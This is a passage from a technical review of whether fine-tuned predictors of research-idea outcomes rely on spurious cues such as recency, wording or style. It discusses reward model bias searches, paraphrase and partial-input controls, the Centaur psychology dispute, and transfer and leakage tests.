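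The features they found included padding, polished language and restating the details of the user's question. Idea pairs might contain a cue like the last one, a summary that closely matches the research goal. When they retrained one reward model on examples in which the worse answer had these features, its accuracy on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that improvement did not depend on the discovered cues. On a second test of bias, the targeted examples raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%.

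### Telling a bias from good judgment

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a second judge to separate biases from features of substance. They count a feature as a bias only if adding it raises the reward model's score while Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the version without it. A language model proposes features from a sample of scored answers, and the program keeps the most promising ones, varies them and tests again. Three models make the edits, so one model's editing habits are less likely to explain the result.

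They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which was then at the top of a leading benchmark for reward models. Seventeen candidates survived the search, and ten of them passed a final test on new questions. In one strange case, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words when the question was about politics. The search reached this cue through earlier candidates involving spelling mistakes, repeated words and extra spacing. It also found a more worrying bias on questions about events that never happened. Invented details raised the score of those answers by an average of 2.5 points, although the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

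Outcome predictors lack a comparable second judge, since neither experts nor untuned models could reliably pick the winners in the data of Wen and colleagues. But the ten successes out of seventeen show the value of checking on fresh data, because all seventeen had already passed an earlier round of significance tests. Wen and colleagues used a fixed threshold and a single test set. On a subset of 500 pairs, an accuracy near 62% has a margin of error of about four points, so a borderline hypothesis could pass or fail by chance.

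Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, propose cues before looking at the model's answers, which avoids confusing what the model prefers with what is correct. They gave a language model 30 examples of a task, such as deciding loan applications, and had it list features that could affect a decision. They then wrote versions of each application with and without each feature, and compared the decisions of seven models on up to 2,500 applications. They corrected for the number of features tested, and looked for features that affected decisions but that the models did not cite in their written reasoning.

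This design can detect small effects. Two of the models approved loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often when the tone was more formal. A threshold that requires an accuracy gap of at least 20 points is much less sensitive, although accuracy gaps and shifts in approval are different measures. One drawback is that a quality check removed 42% of the proposed features because the edits also changed something else. Another is that Arcuschin and colleagues leave it to the user to decide whether a feature is a bias or a legitimate reason, which is often the hard part for research ideas.

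### How much the cues explain together

Testing cues one at a time doesn't show how much of a predictor's accuracy they explain together. Movva and colleagues measured this for human preferences between chatbot answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other in each pair. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents its input with a few active features, reduced each difference to about four features out of 32. A language model read five example pairs for each feature and gave it a name, and the researchers kept only the names that matched new examples.

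They then estimated how each feature affects the chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. In data from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, structured formatting raised the win rate by 19 percentage points and refusing lowered it by 31. Across seven datasets, the features together achieved an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. The researchers calculated that these few nameable features provided 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance.

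The same calculation on the 6,000 training pairs of Wen and colleagues would show which cues the model could have learned. Movva and colleagues note that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them". They excluded questions with objectively correct answers because they doubted that their numerical representation would capture correctness. Idea pairs do have correct answers, so such features should predict the winners less well. If the features were almost as accurate as the fine-tuned model, that would be a strong warning that the model may rely on spurious cues.

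Other researchers summarize a set of preferences in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into a short list of principles, which can reveal biases in the feedback. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, searches for written grading instructions that lead a language model to make the same choices as a reward model. For one group of users, the best instructions reproduced about 76% of the choices on new examples. These instructions rewarded a confident tone, accepting the user's premise, and concrete output even if it had minor errors. A reward model for web pages likewise preferred a page with a better layout although its buttons were broken.

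Instructions that reproduced an outcome predictor's choices could be very informative, especially if they mentioned only novelty and specialization. But 76% agreement leaves about a quarter of the choices unexplained, and those choices could depend on cues that are hard to put into words.

### Cues that a search can miss

Zhong and colleagues tested how often their method finds a known difference by creating 300 pairs of text collections that differed in one relevant respect and one irrelevant one, such as topic and language. Their best version, using GPT-4, named the relevant difference in 27% of cases. This fell to 15% when they left out the purpose of the comparison, and to 8% when they kept the purpose but skipped the checking step. These figures don't directly show what share of cues Wen and colleagues missed, because newer models would probably do better and Wen and colleagues had 500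 attempts. Wang and colleagues withheld the purpose because a model told to look for biases might repeat the familiar ones.

More recent tests with planted biases give better results. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features without mentioning this in its reasoning, and their method detected 85% of these hidden biases. Wang and colleagues found that their proposer could suggest a planted feature even when its effect on the score was weak compared with random noise. The proposer did best when only some of the sampled answers had the feature. The triple spaces were found only because one sampled answer contained a typing error.

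A cue may also matter in only one area. Skywork-V2-8B showed no preference for lists on a broad mixture of questions, but a strong one on requests for how-to guides. A predictor could similarly favour complex methods in robotics but not in language processing, and an average over all 1,585 test pairs could hide this. Running the search separately for each field would help detect such cues, though each search would have fewer pairs to use.

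Familiar cues still need to be tested even when an automated search is used. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found preferences for the style of particular models and for the order of answers.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model itself to guide a search for new examples that the model misjudges, so nobody has to name a cue. This is harder for research ideas. People can usually recognise a bad chatbot answer by reading it, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out whether a predictor has misjudged a new research idea.

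## Rewriting or removing parts of the input

Splitting a test set compares accuracy on different pairs, so a gap may only mean that some pairs are harder to judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the descriptions and retesting the predictor on the same pairs. If they change a cue but not the method, a sound predictor should give the same answer. If they remove information that a sound judgment requires, its accuracy should fall.

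### Famous names on the losing idea

Wen and colleagues tested whether their system favours well-known labs by appending the names of ten labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the summaries of the losing ideas. A system that favoured famous names would then pick the losing ideas more often, but they report that theirs was resilient.

This is reassuring about GPT-4.1's general training, which could easily have taught it to associate those labs with good results, but it is weak evidence about the fine-tuning. The summaries describe methods in a standard format, and if none of them named a lab, no training pair could have rewarded the system for preferring one. A lab's resources could also show in the method, for example in a training procedure that few others could afford, and appending a name does not test for that.

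Accuracy is a coarse measure of such an effect, because it changes only when the system changes its answer. Suppose that a famous name on the losing idea divides the system's odds in the winner's favour by three. A winner with a probability of 0.9 drops to 0.75 and the system still picks it, while one with a probability of 0.6 drops to 0.33 and the system picks the other idea. If the system is confident about most pairs, accuracy will hardly change. Comparing the winner's average probability before and after the edit would reveal the effect.

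Researchers could also check whether the test catches a model that does rely on lab names. They could fine-tune a second model on pairs in which the winner usually carries a famous lab's name, then run the same test on it. If that model also passed, the first model's pass would be little evidence that it ignores lab names.

### A paraphrase of the winning idea

Mule and colleagues tested whether their models depend on wording. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro to restate the winning idea in every test pair, changing the sentence structure and word choice but not the information. They left the losing idea unchanged.

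| How Qwen3-8B learned | Original text | Winner paraphrased | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 77.1% | 80.4% | +3.3 (−0.6 to 7.1) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | 74.9% | +2.2 (−2.0 to 6.3) |
| Reasoning from papers, then reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 71.4% | 68.4% | −3.0 (−7.2 to 1.4) |
| Reasoning from papers, then reinforcement learning (Dr. GRPO) | 71.4% | 71.0% | −0.3 (−4.5 to 3.9) |
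| Reasoning written by GPT-5, then reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 67.3% | −1.6 (−6.1 to 2.8) |

None of the changes is statistically significant in their analysis. They conclude that the models' decisions are "anchored to the semantics of the idea, not the specific phrasing".

However, the intervals seem to be wider than they should be. For the model fine-tuned directly on labels, the margin of error is what one would expect from two unrelated test sets of 869 pairs each:

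$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.771 \times 0.229}{869} + \frac{0.804 \times 0.196}{869}} \approx 0.038$$

In fact both tests use the same pairs, so a pair that is hard in one is probably hard in the other, and much of this variation cancels out. A paired comparison counts only the pairs whose result changed. If $w$ pairs went from wrong to right and $l$ pairs went from right to wrong, the change is significant at the 5% level when

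$$\frac{w - l}{\sqrt{w + l}} > 1.96$$

The gain of 3.3 points amounts to 29 pairs. If pairs were independent, it would be significant unless the paraphrase changed the result on about 220 pairs or more, a quarter of the test set. Pairs that share an idea are not independent, however, so this limit is too high. If the true standard error were 1.7 times as large, the limit would fall to about 76 pairs, or 9%. In that case, either the gain is real or the paraphrase changed the result on at least 9% of the pairs. Mule and colleagues could settle this by reporting how many results changed in each direction.

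A gain is a strange outcome for this test, since rewriting a description can't improve the method. One possible reason is that rewriting only the winners adds a new cue, because Gemini has then restated every winning description and none of the losing ones. A predictor that recognised the restated text could score 100% by always preferring it, or zero by always rejecting it, without considering the methods. Fein and colleagues found that reward models do have such preferences, favouring the style of particular language models.

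The new cue can also hide the loss of an old one. Suppose the original descriptions of winning ideas sound slightly more confident, and a paraphrase removes this difference, which lowers the predictor's accuracy by five points. If the predictor also gives higher scores to text in Gemini's style, and this raises accuracy by eight points, the net gain is three points. The change looks small even though the predictor depends on wording in two ways.

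### A better rewriting test

Rewriting both ideas in the same style would give neither an advantage. If the rewriting preserved the meaning, a fall in accuracy would then suggest that the predictor had relied on the original wording. Researchers could also rewrite only the loser. A preference for the new style would lower accuracy in that test and raise it when only the winner is rewritten, so comparing the two results would measure that preference.

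Someone also has to check that the paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Mule and colleagues instructed Gemini to preserve every technical detail, but they don't describe checking whether it did. A paraphrase might drop an unusual loss function, or explain a step that the original left vague. A reader who doesn't know which idea won could list the components of the original and the paraphrase and compare the lists.

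Edits often change more than researchers intend, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with loan applications. Edits should be small, so that they don't make a feature more conspicuous than usual. Researchers should test both adding the feature and removing it. Most of the features that He and colleagues tried on reward models failed at least one of these two tests.

Even a perfect paraphrase test covers only a few of the suspected cues. A faithful paraphrase keeps all of a method's components, so it also keeps the signs of the method's age, complexity and fit to the task. A predictor that always picked the newer method would pass the test. It is difficult to test for these cues by editing, because replacing an old component with a modern one changes the method, and the new method's performance is unknown until someone runs the experiment.

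### Comparing programs without the data

Removing information avoids that difficulty because the correct answer stays the same. Zheng and colleagues did this with language models that they prompted but did not fine-tune. The models compared two programs written for the same machine learning problem, and normally also received a report on the data.

To produce the report, GPT-5.1 wrote a script that computed facts about the data, such as how often each category occurs. A person checked that the script had run properly, and GPT-5.1 turned the script's output into prose. In one example, the output showed that only 8.5% of the cases were positive. The report warned that the data were unbalanced and recommended a different measure of success.

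Zheng and colleagues then varied this information across all 18,438 pairs. They did not require the same answer in both orders, so guessing would score 50%.

| Information given | Accuracy | Points above chance | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; a rule picks the more complex program | 50.8% | 0.8 | 7% |
| Task description and programs | 56.7% | 6.7 | 59% |
| The same, with unrelated data context | 56.8% | 6.8 | 60% |
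| The same, with statistics on the right data | 59.0% | 9.0 | 80% |
| The same, with the full report on the right data | 61.3% | 11.3 | 100% |

The share of the above-chance accuracy that depends on having the right report is

$$\frac{61.3 - 56.7}{61.3 - 50} \approx 41\%$$

The other 59% remains without it. As a control, Zheng and colleagues added the unrelated context, which lengthens the prompt without adding relevant content. Accuracy barely changed, so the benefit comes from the content of the right report and not just from a longer prompt.

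The 41% is a rough figure. Treating the pairs as independent gives the 4.6-point difference a margin of error of about one point, which puts the share between about a third and a half. The true range is wider because the same program can appear in up to 49 pairs.

Half of the 4.6 points came from adding the statistics and half from replacing them with the written report. Since the report can include advice on how to approach the problem, some of the gain from the report may reflect GPT-5.1's judgment about modelling as well as the facts about the data. The model that compared the programs also needed to reason about this information, and it scored only 55.9% when it had to answer without reasoning first.

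Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models succeed by understanding the data rather than by simple complexity heuristics. The complexity rule's low score is evidence against that one shortcut. But even without the report, the models got most of their advantage over guessing, and the experiment does not show how. They may have used sound general knowledge, for example that a large pretrained network usually beats a small one trained from scratch, or surface features of the code other than complexity. The task description also gave them some information about the data, so this was not a test of the code alone.

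### Controls for idea pairs

A partial-input baseline is a stricter test of what a dataset gives away. Researchers remove the same part of the input from every training and test example, train a new predictor on what is left and measure its accuracy. The new predictor can't use the missing part, so its accuracy must come from the rest. In natural language inference, researchers used this method to show that one of the two sentences was often enough to predict the answer.

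Four such controls would suit idea pairs:

| What the new predictor gets | What high accuracy would mean |
|---|---|
| Both ideas but no research goal | Picking the winner seldom requires knowing the benchmark |
| One idea and the goal | Winners and losers look different even without a rival |
| Only counts of the words in each description | Vocabulary predicts the winner without an account of how the method works |
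| Only a guess at which idea is the paper's own | The origin of an idea predicts the winner |

Neither Wen and colleagues nor Mule and colleagues report any of these controls. Wen and colleagues measured how retrieved papers affected untuned GPT-4.1 but don't report how the fine-tuned model performs without those papers. Mule and colleagues have released their dataset, so other researchers could run the first three controls on it. The fourth applies only to pairs from a single paper, such as Wen and colleagues' pairs.

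High accuracy without the research goal in its input would contradict the idea that the predictor's predictions depend on how well each method suits the benchmark. It would not prove that the predictor uses a spurious feature, because some methods are better than others on almost every benchmark.

Mule and colleagues offer one example as evidence that their fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B do not rely on superficial features of the text. A method called the Efficient Audio Transformer had the best score on one sound-classification benchmark but ranked much lower on another, and the models correctly favoured it only on the first.

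A single example can't support such a general conclusion, but the same idea would make a good test on a larger scale. Researchers could collect every case in which the same two methods compete on two benchmarks with opposite results. A predictor that ignored the goal would pick the same method both times and get exactly one of the two right. Length, age and writing style would be no help, because only the goal changes between the two comparisons. The test would also show whether the predictor changes its answer when it should. A paraphrase test can't show this, because a predictor that ignored most of the text could still pass.

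The one-idea control needs careful interpretation, because it doesn't have to reach 77% to account for a 77% result. Suppose that a predictor gives each idea a score without looking at the other. Suppose also that the scores of winners and losers follow bell curves of the same width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart, and that the two scores in a pair are independent. Its accuracy is then

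$$A_{\text{one idea}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) \qquad\quad A_{\text{pair}} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. A pair accuracy of 77% requires $d \approx 1.04$, which gives an accuracy of about 70% on single ideas. A baseline that could tell winners from losers 70% of the time would therefore be enough to explain the whole result, without any direct comparison of the two methods. It would also pass the swap test automatically, because its scores do not depend on the order.

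The easiest control to run is a simple classifier based on word counts. It could take the difference between the two descriptions' counts for each word and learn a weight for that word, much as the model of psychology papers did. It would pick up vocabulary that dates a method, such as the names of components that were popular in a certain year. Word counts don't show which component feeds into which, so a high score would be a clear warning that outcomes can be predicted without that information.

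To test the role of an idea's origin, researchers would train a model to recognise the paper's own method and then always pick that method. If the model recognised it 90% of the time, and the paper's own method won 80% of its comparisons, this rule would be right in

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the pairs that contain one. Only Wen and colleagues' data can show what the real figures are.

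Even if one of these baselines did well, the fine-tuned predictor might be using better information that leads to the same answers. Its accuracy on the pairs that the baseline gets wrong would help to show whether it is. On Mule and colleagues' test set, a baseline that uses only publication dates and picks the newer idea would score about 67%. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was 69.7% on the pairs in which the older idea had won, which are the pairs this baseline gets wrong.

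### What a weaker model's small gain shows

Instead of running such controls, Wen and colleagues cite GPT-3.5-turbo's small gain, to 53.7%, as evidence that their dataset has no "trivial shortcuts that can be easily fit".

The scoring rule weakens this argument, because a model can learn a useful cue and still score badly if it often favours whichever idea comes first. For example, if GPT-3.5-turbo named the same idea in both orders on 70% of the pairs, it was right on 77% of those pairs.

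Something like this happened in Mule and colleagues' experiment. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored only 56.5%, not much more than GPT-3.5-turbo scored on the other dataset. But it was right on 80.6% of the pairs it judged consistently, close to Qwen3-8B's 81.7%, though Llama judged fewer pairs consistently and these may have been easier. Its low overall score came largely from inconsistency rather than a failure to learn what correlates with winning.

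The Llama result is also a counterexample to the argument, because always picking the newer idea would score more than ten points higher than Llama did on the same test set. Someone who fine-tuned only Llama and reasoned as Wen and colleagues do would have concluded that the data contained no easy shortcut. However, the date is not quite a trivial cue, because a model has to infer it.

The small gain is still evidence against the crudest shortcuts. If a single word nearly always identified the winner, even a model with a strong preference for one position should have improved more. A word-count classifier would test this more directly, and it would have no preference for either position if it used the difference between the two descriptions' word counts.

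### Patterns that no single part reveals

A partial-input baseline that fails is also weak evidence that a dataset is free of shortcuts. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by planting code words in a dataset for natural language inference. They added one of three code words to the first sentence of each example and one of three others to the second. The combination determined the label:

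| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First sentence has A** | implies | neither | contradicts |
| **First sentence has C** | contradicts | implies | neither |
| **First sentence has E** | neither | contradicts | implies |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither the A in the first sentence nor the B in the second predicts the label on its own. A model that sees both can get every example right without understanding either sentence. Both single-sentence baselines would stay at chance on the code words, and the dataset would appear free of spurious features.

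Feng and colleagues found a milder version in real data. A classifier built on BERT got 88.3% of the examples right with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so one extra word was enough for 15% of the examples that had seemed to require the whole first sentence. In one example, the second sentence is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". A person would not consider that word sufficient evidence, but the model correctly predicted a contradiction, apparently because children near a camera in the training data tend to be smiling.

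Several of the suspected cues in idea pairs are comparisons, so a baseline that sees only one idea could miss them. Suppose three methods date from 2019, 2021 and 2023, and the newer of any two always wins. The 2021 method beats one rival and loses to the other, so its description alone doesn't predict the result. A predictor that sees both descriptions and can tell which method is newer will always be right.

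The baseline without a research goal can also miss a spurious cue. Suppose the winner is usually the idea whose summary shares more words with the goal. Removing the goal would remove this cue and lower accuracy, which would look like evidence that the predictor considers how well each method suits the benchmark, even if it had only been matching words. To find this cue, researchers would have to give a predictor only the number of words each summary shares with the goal.

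No list of such baselines can be complete. SWAG, a test of everyday reasoning, was filtered with partial-input and other simple classifiers to remove examples that were too easy. According to Feng and colleagues, BERT still solved the finished dataset easily when given the full input.

### Removing the instructions from Centaur

The most extensive published removal tests on a comparable fine-tuned model come from a dispute in psychology. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict participants' choices in psychology experiments. The training data were transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. A typical transcript contains the instructions, then what the participant saw, chose and received in each round.

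Centaur's average loss on new participants was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists designed for particular tasks. This means Centaur typically gave the participant's choice a probability of about 64%, while those models gave it 57%.

Binz and colleagues also had a natural equivalent of a paraphrase test. In one experiment in Centaur's fine-tuning data, participants travel to planets by spaceship in search of treasure. Other researchers had run the same task with magic carpets, a story that was not in that data. Centaur still predicted those participants' choices better than the specialised model did, with a loss of 0.51 against 0.61. Because real people had taken part in the rewritten version, Binz and colleagues did not have to assume that people would choose the same way under both stories.

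In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu were among the first to suspect that Centaur relied on a shortcut. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating an option or alternating between two, so a model might predict the next choice from earlier ones while making little use of information about the task. They found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when given only a participant's past choices.

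Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested three changes to the input on the four tasks where Centaur had predicted people best: deleting the instructions, deleting everything except the past choices, and replacing the instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when it had only the past choices. It did best with the original text in every case. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

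The misleading instruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices rather than follow the prompt. If the transcript shows someone choosing several different options, the best prediction is that they will keep doing so, regardless of the instruction at the top. Past choices are also evidence about a person's next choice, so a perfect predictor should beat chance when it sees nothing else. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Burr, an outside commentator, said that four tasks could not refute the broader programme, but thought that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof".

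Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested the charge on many more tasks. They fine-tuned smaller models on the same transcripts, then removed information step by step in 27 experiments, using eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each step they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

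Here $k$ is the number of options, $\ln k$ is the loss from guessing evenly among them, and the two $L$ terms are the model's losses with the reduced and the full text. With two options, guessing has a loss of 0.693. If the loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53 when the instructions are removed, then $R = 0.163/0.193 \approx 0.84$.

| What the models saw | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
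| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Minimal instructions, with vague phrases in place of what participants saw and received | −0.12 |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −0.26 |

The vague version is the most informative. It replaces details with phrases like "a shape" or "some points", which removes the content of each round but keeps the layout. The models then did worse than guessing, so they could not have been relying on the layout and past choices alone. The result also fits part of Liu and Ding's finding, since removing the instructions lowered performance only slightly. Xie and Zhu's result for past choices held on their two tasks that involve sequences of choices, but not on average across the 27 experiments.

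Oh and Gobet shuffled the earlier rounds of two experiments to test whether the models' predictions changed only when they should. In one experiment, participants judged unrelated sets of objects, so the order should not matter, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. In the other, each offer depended on the participant's previous answer, and shuffling did change the predictions. A model that ignored earlier rounds would have passed only the first test.

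Oh and Gobet's experiment shows that the existing models use the content, however, but not how well a model could do without it, because they did not train new models on the reduced transcripts. A model that only lacked information could score zero by guessing evenly. The existing models had negative values of $R$ because the altered transcripts led them to make confident mistakes, perhaps because they had seen nothing similar in training.

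Two other studies give reasons for caution about Centaur's good predictions. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's behavior on a card-sorting task outside its fine-tuning data less well than a model designed for that task. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) described a different task, involving spaceships or magic carpets, to ordinary language models. Some of these models matched people's choices about as well as Centaur did, without fine-tuning on the task. Centaur's accuracy on that task is therefore not strong evidence that fine-tuning taught it something special about human thinking.

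For idea pairs, researchers could hide the research goal from an existing predictor and train a new one that never sees it. If only the existing predictor lost accuracy, it must have been using the goal, although a predictor can reach the same accuracy without it. If neither lost accuracy, the 77% accuracy would be little evidence that the predictor can judge whether a method suits a particular benchmark.

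## Testing on unpublished ideas, later papers and other fields

Researchers can also look for spurious features by testing the predictor on ideas from a different source. If it relies on a feature that works only on published papers, its accuracy should fall on ideas that nobody selected for publication. Researchers don't have to guess the feature in advance, as they do when they split a test set or rewrite descriptions.

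However, accuracy responds only weakly when a cue stops working. In the simple model of cue-following, a predictor follows a cue on a share $r$ of the pairs and judges the rest by substance. If the cue points to the winner in a share $s_1$ of the old pairs and $s_2$ of the new ones, and the pairs are otherwise equally hard, then

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = r\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

The model that Mule and colleagues fine-tuned directly on labels behaves as if it followed the date on about 15% of pairs. The newer idea wins 72% of their test pairs from different years. If newer ideas won only half the time, the model's accuracy would fall by 0.15 × 0.22, or about 3.3 points. A drop this small would be statistically significant only with about 1,250 pairs in each test set. A larger drop could have other causes, such as harder pairs or an unfamiliar field, so it wouldn't prove that the predictor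 had relied on a cue.

### Thirty-three unpublished ideas

Wen and colleagues tested their system on ideas that had never appeared online. The ideas came from an experiment in which Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*) gave each of 43 researchers a randomly chosen idea for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had written some of the ideas, and a language model had written the others. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing their idea and wrote a short paper about it, whatever the result. The data therefore include methods that failed, which conference papers seldom report.

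Wen and colleagues took 35 ideas from this project, paired each with its baseline and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. Their system was right on 21 (63.6%), with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%. Someone who guessed at random, but stuck to each guess when the order changed, would do at least this well 8% of the time. A system with a true accuracy of 77% would do this badly or worse 6% of the time. The test therefore can't confidently rule out either random guessing or a true accuracy of 77%.

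Every pair sets a new idea against a baseline, so the system also has to beat the trivial rules of always picking the new idea and always picking the baseline. Wen and colleagues don't report how many of the new ideas won. The main results of Si and colleagues are reviewers' scores, which don't give this count either. The system beat both rules only if the new idea won between 13 and 20 of the 33 comparisons. With more wins, always picking the new idea would have done at least as well, and with fewer, always picking the baseline would have.

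The reviewers' scores suggest that many of the new ideas were disappointing. After reading about the experiments, reviewers rated the effectiveness of the experts' ideas at 4.8 out of 10 on average, and that of the language model's ideas at 4.1. If the baselines often won, a system that simply favoured new ideas would have done poorly, and 21 correct answers would be some evidence that the system wasn't doing this. Wen and colleagues could settle whether it was by reporting accuracy separately for pairs the new idea won and pairs the baseline won.

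It would also help to know how the system did on the language model's ideas, which make up about half of the set. Before the experiments, reviewers gave these ideas an expected effectiveness score of 6.0, compared with 4.8 for the experts' ideas, but that lead disappeared after the experiments. Something about the language model's proposals had led experienced researchers to overrate them, and an outcome predictor could make the same mistake. This matters because people would probably use a predictor mainly to sort proposals written by language models.

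The test also differs from real use because Wen and colleagues extracted the descriptions from the finished papers, not from the original proposals. The people who wrote those papers already knew the results and had changed about three details per project along the way, such as the dataset or the wording of the prompts.

The fall from 77% to 63.6% may have little to do with whether the ideas were published. All 33 unpublished ideas concern language processing, and the system scored 64.4% on the 45 published language-processing pairs in the comparison with experts. Both samples are small, but they give no evidence that the system does worse on unpublished ideas than on published ones from the same field.

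### From leaderboards to conference papers

Mule and colleagues had many more pairs for their transfer tests. Wen and colleagues lent them a private test set, which by then had 1,750 pairs. None of these pairs shared an idea with the leaderboard training data. Mule and colleagues also built a test from leaderboards in other fields, which includes 52 pairs of papers from 2025. All the scores in the table are swap-consistent accuracies.

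| Model | Own test set | Wen and colleagues' test set | Other fields | Other fields, 2025 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, labels only | 77.1% | 63.4% | 45.7% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning only | 72.7% | 65.9% | 46.0% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 61.8% | 48.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 67.5% | 49.1% | 53.8% |
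| Qwen3-8B, reasoning by GPT-5, then reinforcement learning | 68.9% | 56.5% | 41.1% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5, highest reasoning setting | 61.1% | not reported | 46.0% | 48.1% |

On the pairs from conference papers, the best version scored 67.5%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. Mule and colleagues conclude from this comparison that their models have learned transferable knowledge about scientific methods. However, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0% after fine-tuning on conference pairs, though it is also a much larger model and could use retrieved papers.

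The version that did best on its own test set dropped the most on conference papers, by almost 14 points, while the version trained with Dr. GRPO dropped by four. The first version was trained on labels alone, which may have fitted it more closely to features of leaderboards. Its predictions may also have become less consistent when the order of the ideas changed, but Mule and colleagues don't report consistency for this test.

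The transfer is evidence against reliance on cues from how one team built its dataset. Wen and colleagues used a different pipeline to write their summaries, so a quirk of wording in the leaderboard descriptions would probably not help a model on those summaries. But both teams took their ideas from published papers, so a cue that comes from publishing, such as recency, could carry over.

Invented numbers show how far such a shared cue could go. Suppose the newer idea wins 75% of the conference pairs, and a predictor can tell from the descriptions which idea is newer 85% of the time. If it always picks the idea that seems newer, and does so in both orders, its accuracy is

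$$0.85 \times 0.75 + 0.15 \times 0.25 = 67.5\%$$

That equals the best version's score and requires no judgment about the methods. Mule and colleagues could check for this by splitting the conference pairs by date, as they did with their own. If their models also did well on pairs where the older idea won, the transfer would be much better evidence.

### Other fields and later years

The test on other fields has 705 pairs from 46 leaderboards, on topics such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The papers date from 2024 or later. GPT-5 wrote the descriptions so that their style would differ from that of the training data. Mule and colleagues set no minimum gap between the two scores in a pair this time, so the test includes near-ties that nobody could predict reliably.

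Four of the five fine-tuned versions scored between 46% and 49%, about the same as GPT-5. These scores are well above the 25% expected from a separate coin flip for each order, but slightly below the 50% expected from guesses that stay the same in both orders. If the version trained only on labels was as consistent as on its own test set (94%), it was right on 48% of the pairs it judged consistently, which is no better than guessing. If it was consistent on only 65% of pairs, it was right on 70% of those. Mule and colleagues don't report its consistency in other fields, so its score is compatible with either no transfer or quite a lot.

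Mule and colleagues also looked at 51 pairs in which the idea with the better overall leaderboard rank did worse on the particular metric. The Dr. GRPO version picked the right idea in 31 of them, which they take as proof that it uses the metric. The version trained only on labels picked the right idea in 17. With five versions tested on so few pairs, one success could easily be luck.

The 52 pairs from 2025 were meant to rule out memorised results. The best version got 30 right (57.7%), with a 95% interval from 44% to 70%. GPT-5 got 25 right at its highest reasoning setting and 27 at its medium one. A lead of three to five pairs is too small to support Mule and colleagues' conclusion that the improvement comes from fine-tuning, not memorisation. None of the versions did worse on these pairs than on the full test of other fields, which is mildly reassuring.

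Predicting outcomes in the natural sciences seems to be harder still. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 expert-written questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from studies published after March 2025. Some questions are multiple-choice, and others require a number or a written prediction. Fifteen language models, none fine-tuned for the task, were right between 14% and 26% of the time, and human experts were right about 20% of the time.

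The experts knew much better than the models which questions they could answer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without an experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of how predictable they judged the outcome to be. A predictor that relied on a cue could show the same flat accuracy, because a cue suggests an answer whether or not the outcome is predictable, but plain overconfidence would look the same. These questions also come from published studies, so they are still subject to publication selection.

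### Memorised results and leaked answers

A predictor can also score well because its training data included the results. This fault needs different checks from reliance on a spurious feature. A model that had memorised the outcomes would be right whether the newer or the older idea had won, so it would pass every test that splits the pairs by a cue. Testing only on papers published after the model's training removes memorised results but leaves the cues in place.

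The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes feature leakage, where the input contains information that was not available when the prediction should have been made, from parametric leakage, where the model's parameters contain the answers. Wen and colleagues guard against both by applying their cutoff of June 1, 2024 to the test pairs and the retrieved papers.

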